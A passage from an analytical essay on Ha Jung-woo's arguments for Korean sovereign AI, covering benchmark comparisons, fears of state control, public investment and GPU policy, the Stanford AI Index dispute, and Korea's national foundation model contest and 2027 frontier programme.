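One objection to Ha's argument is that foreign models can learn Korean. KMMLU contained evidence for this in early 2024. The best downloadable model scored 50.5 per cent, only three points behind HyperCLOVA X, although its developers had trained it mainly on English and Chinese. Polyglot-Ko, an open model trained only on Korean, did little better than guessing. Son and colleagues attribute this to the computing power used in training. A Korean developer with a small budget may therefore get a better Korean model by adapting a strong foreign one than by starting from scratch. EEVE, a small Korean adaptation of an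 English-centred model, scored 43.4 per cent on KMMLU, about the same as the smaller version of HyperCLOVA X.

Foreign models have since improved at Korean. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Asia Economy's *GPT-5 Doubles Speed on Simple Questions* reported that it scored above expert level on Korean-language benchmarks. Burkert and colleagues had models translate difficult English texts into Korean and back, and a panel of three AI models judged how much of the meaning survived. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.79 for Korean, GPT-5.4 scored 0.82 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.85. Opus 4.8 scored 0.89 for German, so the gap between Korean and a major European language had become small. The researchers placed Korean in their top group of languages, despite its small share of the web, because the leading AI companies invest in it specifically.

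A model that translates well may still lack full command of the language. In the same benchmark, linguists wrote sentences that depended on grammar English doesn't have, and most models did little better than chance at spotting the errors. However, the linguists deliberately kept the hardest sentences. Burkert and colleagues also tested no Korean-built model, so the results don't show whether one would do better.

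Naver's claims became narrower over the same period. In 2024 the company compared HyperCLOVA X directly with GPT-4. For its 2025 and 2026 models, it claimed good Korean results mainly against models of similar size. However, a version of the 2025 model that can read images matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and mathematics questions from the Korean university entrance exam. These models may perform well for their size, but the comparisons don't show that Koreans need a Korean model to get good answers in Korean.

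### Who decides what counts as Korean

A government can use a national model to push its own views as well as to protect the country's values. The Korea Economic Institute, a registered US agent of a South Korean state institute, raises this concern. It cites reports that Ernie Bot, a Chinese rival to ChatGPT, repeats the positions of Chinese officials and state media. Beijing has also introduced a chatbot fed with Xi Jinping's political philosophy. Vladimir Putin has justified a Russian sovereign AI by saying that Western models are biased against Moscow, an argument close to Ha's about slanted data.

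South Korea is a democracy, and nothing comparable has come to light there. But its government chooses which companies' models to fund, and Herald Business reported that it eliminated Naver Cloud from the competition for that funding. A company that hopes for public money has a reason to keep its models from giving answers that would embarrass ministers.

Naver mainly responds to worries about control by arguing that many national models protect diversity. Its founder, Lee Hae-jin, made this case at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to the company. He said that a search engine lets people choose among several results, but an AI usually gives one answer, and that this matters most for children and teenagers. If a few AIs dominate, he argued, people's understanding of history will shrink to the answers those AIs give. Ha makes the same claim about diversity on his slide.

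Lee quoted a line about controlling the past from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. NAVER Cloud named the novel that August in its own essay warning about control of information. The government controls information in the novel, but the essay warns about foreign companies dominating the market. It doesn't discuss what would stop a government from steering a national model.

The claim about diversity holds for the world as a whole but is much weaker for any one person. Fifty national models would offer more variety than three American ones, but a Korean who used only the Korean model would still get one answer. Lee's point about single answers is a good argument for giving people several models to compare, including foreign ones.

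People in the same country also don't all share the same values. KoSBi was created because models that write Korean can reproduce prejudices against groups within Korean society, and building SQuARe meant deciding which answers to sensitive questions were acceptable. Under Naver's looser definition, sovereign AI should reflect a country's norms, but Naver doesn't explain who would decide what those norms are when Koreans disagree. Some critics in Seoul see the call to use HyperCLOVA X as plain nationalism and compare it to the buy-Korean movement after the financial crisis of the late 1990s.

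Taiwan's experience gives Ha some support. The Taiwanese developed their own model, TAIDE, to avoid relying on Ernie Bot, although Ernie Bot handles Chinese well. They evidently cared about who controlled the model as well as how well it handled their language.

Smaller groups can apply the same reasoning within a country. The Goethe-Institut's *Reimagining AI as Commons* describes a South Korean project that helps people without technical training collect their own cultural data. They use it to make LoRA models, small add-ons that adjust an existing AI model. The project aims to resist the homogenising effect of both corporate and state-controlled systems. Such an add-on can represent a town or a minority as easily as a nation, but it still depends on a base model that someone else has trained.

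## National competitiveness and what he asked of the state

Training the base models that others adapt takes money, chips and researchers. Ha argued that Korea had started this work early but was losing its lead because its government and investors spent too little. He therefore wanted the state to pay for much more of it.

### An early start and a shrinking lead

Naver introduced HyperCLOVA, the predecessor of HyperCLOVA X, in May 2021, about a year after OpenAI's GPT-3. HyperCLOVA had 204 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. A chart in Ha's April 2024 slides shows Naver among the world's first three developers at that scale. By May 2023, four other Korean companies (Kakao, KT, SK Telecom and LG) had also built very large models, according to Daum's *Lack of Korean model to combat global AI raises industry concerns*.

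In August 2024 Ha told Yoo that ChatGPT had prompted other governments to act. He said France, Germany, Japan and Canada were offering their industries direct and indirect support worth billions of dollars, while Korea was hesitant or unable to invest directly.

Canada and Germany had promised sums of that size. In April 2024 Canada announced a C$2.4 billion package for AI (about US$1.8 billion), including C$2 billion for computing power. Germany's research ministry planned to spend more than €1.6 billion (about $1.7 billion) on AI over a four-year parliamentary term. Korea promised more than either. Also in April 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol pledged 9.4 trillion won (about $6.9 billion) for AI and AI chips by 2027. The three sums cover different years and purposes, so they aren't directly comparable, but Ha's complaint is easier to defend if it was about the kind of support rather than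 the total. Japan, for example, had been giving model developers computing resources since February 2024 through a programme of its economy ministry, METI.

Ha's claims about private investment were better supported. Private investors put $1.33 billion into Korean AI in 2024, down from $1.39 billion the year before, and Korea's world ranking fell from ninth to eleventh, The Korea Times reported. China attracted seven times as much and the United States 82 times as much.

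### The dispute over Stanford's AI Index

The April 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field, listed no foundation models from Korea, which seemed to show that the country had no lead to lose. It listed 109 from the United States, 20 from China, eight from Britain and four from the United Arab Emirates. The same edition ranked Korea first in AI patents per person, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads in AI Patent Numbers*.

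Ha replied on social media two days after publication (Lee, 2024; the original news report survives as a blog repost). He objected that Stanford had taken its count from a paper by its own researchers that left out many important models. HyperCLOVA was missing although it had nearly 100 citations, dozens of related papers and an interface that outside developers could use. The 2023 edition had included it, according to an apparent copy of his post in *(above) Opinions and inflection point views on the market*, by the blogger wkdnsskfk. Stanford had warned that Korean and Chinese models might be missing.

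Ha was right that the survey's count of zero was wrong. But citations and papers that prove a model exists don't prove it can compete, and Ha himself argued that Korea was falling behind. Some Koreans found the outcry embarrassing. *The Sad Reality of Domestic AI* (Dr. Kim's Network, 2024) listed the public protests against the survey's authors, and the publication of emails with them, among the troubling trends in Korean AI.

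Korea's count then rose from one "notable" model in the 2025 edition, LG's EXAONE 3.5, to five in the April 2026 edition. Ten days after that edition came out, the technology news site Digital Today reported, the science ministry announced that Stanford would correct the figure to eight because the ministry had pointed out omissions. The index evidently still missed Korean models unless someone complained. One of the eight was Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Sync, which the ministry had three months earlier refused to accept as home-built.

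### Money, chips and people

Ha's most general request was for public money. He told Yoo that the government should help channel massive investment into AI, and he had long argued that Korean companies could not compete with the American giants alone. In 2025 Lee Jae-myung's incoming government promised 100 trillion won of public and private investment, far more than any figure on record from Ha.

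He also wanted the state to own GPUs. The worry was that a few large companies would end up with the chips. According to BizHankook, Ha answered that if the chips were government assets, the state could guarantee "fair distribution and transparent utilization". In return, the companies that used them would share their results as open source. Public ownership makes sharing possible, but somebody still has to decide who gets the chips, and Ha left that question open. The new government set a target of 50,000 GPUs.

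Ha praised Korea for starting to train AI specialists as early as 2019 but complained that "they are leaving the country". Figures reported by The Korea Times support him. Korea's net loss of AI talent rose from 0.41 per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2023 to 1.51 in 2024, although LinkedIn members may not be typical of Korean researchers. In his remarks to Yoo, Ha offered no plan for keeping these people. More computing power might help, since researchers tend to go where they can run large experiments, but it wouldn't raise their pay, which would also help.

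His requests fitted the government's later plans closely. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the 2026 to 2028 action plan of the national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), has 12 priority areas, including computing infrastructure, talent, AI models and regulatory reform. The committee discussed the draft with a council of ministries' AI officers chaired by Ha, then the president's senior secretary for AI.

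### Promotion ahead of regulation

Ha's advice on legislation seems to have changed within three weeks. At a National Assembly seminar on 31 July 2024, he urged lawmakers to pass a basic act on AI, a general law covering support for the industry and public trust. On 20 August, MLex published the interview in which he advised them to pass narrower laws first and not to spend their energy on an all-encompassing one.

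According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*, Ha also said at the seminar that a good basic act would probably take a long time, so Parliament should quickly pass one law to promote the AI industry and another to teach people to use AI, on separate tracks. The narrower laws he recommended in August had the same purposes. By then he was putting such laws first instead of treating them as a fallback, but in both months he wanted promotion soon and was willing to wait for the rest.

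He misjudged the timing of the basic act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, less than five months after the seminar. The act took effect in January 2026. It supports the industry and places duties on companies whose AI could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

Ha also warned against copying the European Union's AI Act, because Korea's society, politics and law were "completely different". He was blunter in a slide from April 2024, where he begged the audience to think about the truth behind foreign regulation. Below this plea, the slide listed two thresholds for the computing used to train a model: 10²⁵ operations in the EU's law and 10²⁶ in an American executive order. Ha seems to have suspected that such rules serve the countries that write them. The thresholds are weak evidence for that, because at the time they mainly affected the largest developers, most of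 which were American.

### AI risk

The same slides contain Ha's fullest list of the dangers of generative AI. Besides technical faults such as invented facts, he listed deliberate misuse, including fake news, new toxic chemicals and links to weapons of mass destruction. He also listed loss of control, which included excessive reliance on AI and how easily anyone can train a model further. He concluded that having no AI competitiveness is the greatest threat.

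He did take safety seriously in other settings. In May 2024 he was a technical expert for a report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report* quotes him calling a large language model "an extremely powerful double-edged sword". Naver had set up a red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find dangerous uses. In January 2024 it had also opened a safety research centre, which Ha led and which reported directly to the chief executive. He said that companies, governments, universities and international bodies had to cooperate on safety.

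But the slide gives no argument for the ranking, and no estimate of how likely each danger is or how many people it would harm. The harms also differ in kind, since a country that falls behind in AI becomes poorer and more dependent, while a chemical weapon kills people. It is also unclear whether Ha meant the greatest threat to Korea or to the world. The best argument I can construct for him is that a country without skilled developers can't test foreign models or influence international safety rules. But that would make competitiveness a way of dealing with misuse and loss of control, which is no reason to rank them lower. More competitors would also increase the number of powerful models that people could misuse.

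 Ha's worry about further training also sits badly with open release, which he favoured and which lets anyone do exactly that.

### Objections to paying for it

Kim Young-jun of SK Telecom objected that the Korean market is too small to repay the cost. Public money doesn't solve this problem, because it moves the loss from the company to the taxpayer without making the market bigger. A state may still accept the loss for the sake of security, as it does with rice, but then it can't also present the spending as a good investment. SK Telecom later joined the government's competition.

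Kim Myung-joo, president of the International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, thought sovereign AI was a sensible strategy for Naver but was uneasy that Naver, rather than the government, was promoting it. In The Asia Business Daily's *Niche Strategy Is the Solution to Capital Disadvantage*, Kim warned that if only Naver survived, Korea would have a domestic monopoly, and recommended supporting consortia instead of single firms. Kim was in effect applying Ha's own app-store argument to a Korean company. The government later funded consortia, although large companies led most of them.

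Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, questioned the spending in a 2026 column for 헤럴드경제 (Herald Business). Hickok argued that a Korean model would have to keep up with the best in the world, so the state would have to keep paying for it. Hickok preferred research on efficiency and testing, along with small models trained on Korean language and law to supplement open foreign ones. The column's English text converts the project's 200 billion won into $73.5 billion, which is about 500 times too much. The argument about continuing costs doesn't depend on that figure, and the government's plans for 2027 support it.

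### The national foundation model project

The science ministry launched the national foundation model project in June 2025, the month Ha entered government. Before then he had asked for money, chips and support for companies that would share their results. The government decided to run the project as a knockout contest with rules on originality, neither of which Ha had proposed before joining it.

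The ministry chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to evaluate them every six months and cut them to four, then three, then two by 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*. The goal was a model with 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The state offered GPUs, data and help with labour costs, worth up to 200 billion won (about $144 million) in total across the five teams, as Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Jae-myung Administration Launches Sovereign AI Project* reported. Naver Cloud took only data in the first year, because it was leasing GPUs to the government for other teams.

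On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams instead of one. NC AI fell short on benchmarks, and Naver Cloud failed the originality standard. Naver's entry processed images with an encoder, a component that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. Naver had taken the encoder's weights, the values learned in training, from Qwen 2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung explained the rule in a briefing reported in Digital Today's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*. Teams could use open-source designs, but they had to discard the existing weights and train new ones themselves. Naver had kept Alibaba's weights frozen, without training them further. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small,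 but the ministry had already finished its evaluation and did not consider this.

The ministry was testing whether a team had done the training, not whether it controlled the result. Naver had already downloaded the encoder, so borrowing it created little of the dependence Ha had warned about. The rule makes more sense as Ryu defended it, as a way for Korean companies to build skill by designing a model from the start. But "home-built" then describes only the weights, since the teams trained on Nvidia's chips. The rule was also stricter than Ha's own position, which favored catching up quickly over inventing everything at home.

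Naver declined to apply for the vacant place, as Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated* reported, and the start-up Motif Technologies won it. But in September 2026 the state chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to develop a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

### How the models compare with the frontier

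In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, whose model had the best benchmark result among the four remaining teams. The table shows each team's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, alongside the ministry's total. The index scores come from The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026), and the totals from Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

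| Team | Intelligence Index | Share of Motif's index score | Ministry's total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif (eliminated) | 47 | 100% | 65.8 |
| Upstage | 37 | 79% | 69.9 |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 74% | 70.6 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 66% | 69.0 |

The ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' ratings. The index counted for only 25 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to four (16 × 0.25), and Motif lost more than that on usefulness. A ministry that wants companies to adopt Korean models has good reason to care about usefulness. But it is odd to drop the team that had come closest to the world's best models if the aim is to catch up with them.

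Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Korea had kept a place near the front, much as Ha had hoped. But the three surviving teams were well short of the 95 per cent target on this index. The best of them had 79 per cent of Motif's score, and Motif itself ranked behind nine others. Ryu had said in January that some teams outperformed their target models, but each team had chosen its own target.

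### The 2027 frontier programme

By then the ministry doubted that it should spread its GPUs over several teams, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). In October 2026 the ministry announced a separate programme to build a frontier model, with a proposed state investment of 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), more than 20 times the sum first offered to all five teams.

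About 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won to training data, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Each surviving team in the older project was receiving about 1,000 GPUs. The state would buy a stake instead of giving a grant, so that the public would share in any returns, and companies would have to match the state's funding. If parliament approves the budget in December, the ministry hopes to choose a lead developer by February 2027 and start work in March. Single companies, consortia and companies formed for the purpose can apply, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

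Ryu gave two reasons for the change. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, previewed in April 2026, had convinced the government and Korean companies that global competition had entered a new phase. The companies in the existing project had also told him that they would need to pool resources to compete at that level. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon also cited the need to respond to cybersecurity threats, which the export control in June had made more urgent.

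The ministry announced on 18 August that it was considering support for a frontier model. Ha returned to office at the end of the month and called for a review of the existing project. He backed the change of direction but did not start it. The programme does meet his 2024 complaint that Korea would not invest directly.

The older project continues, with two finalists due in February 2027 and a new emphasis on models for particular industries. Bae argues that many uses need cheap, fast and secure models more than the most capable one. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts the two programmes can coexist, because companies and public bodies would probably prefer a successful frontier model. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*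 that the lawmaker Han Dong-hoon rejected the claim that circumstances had changed. Han wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began, and that "What was lacking was our strategy."

Han's criticism is fair, since a target of 95 per cent of the leading models' performance rises whenever those models improve. The new programme has the same problem, with more money at stake. Its stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which anyone can already download, and their developers will have released better ones by the time a Korean team finishes training.
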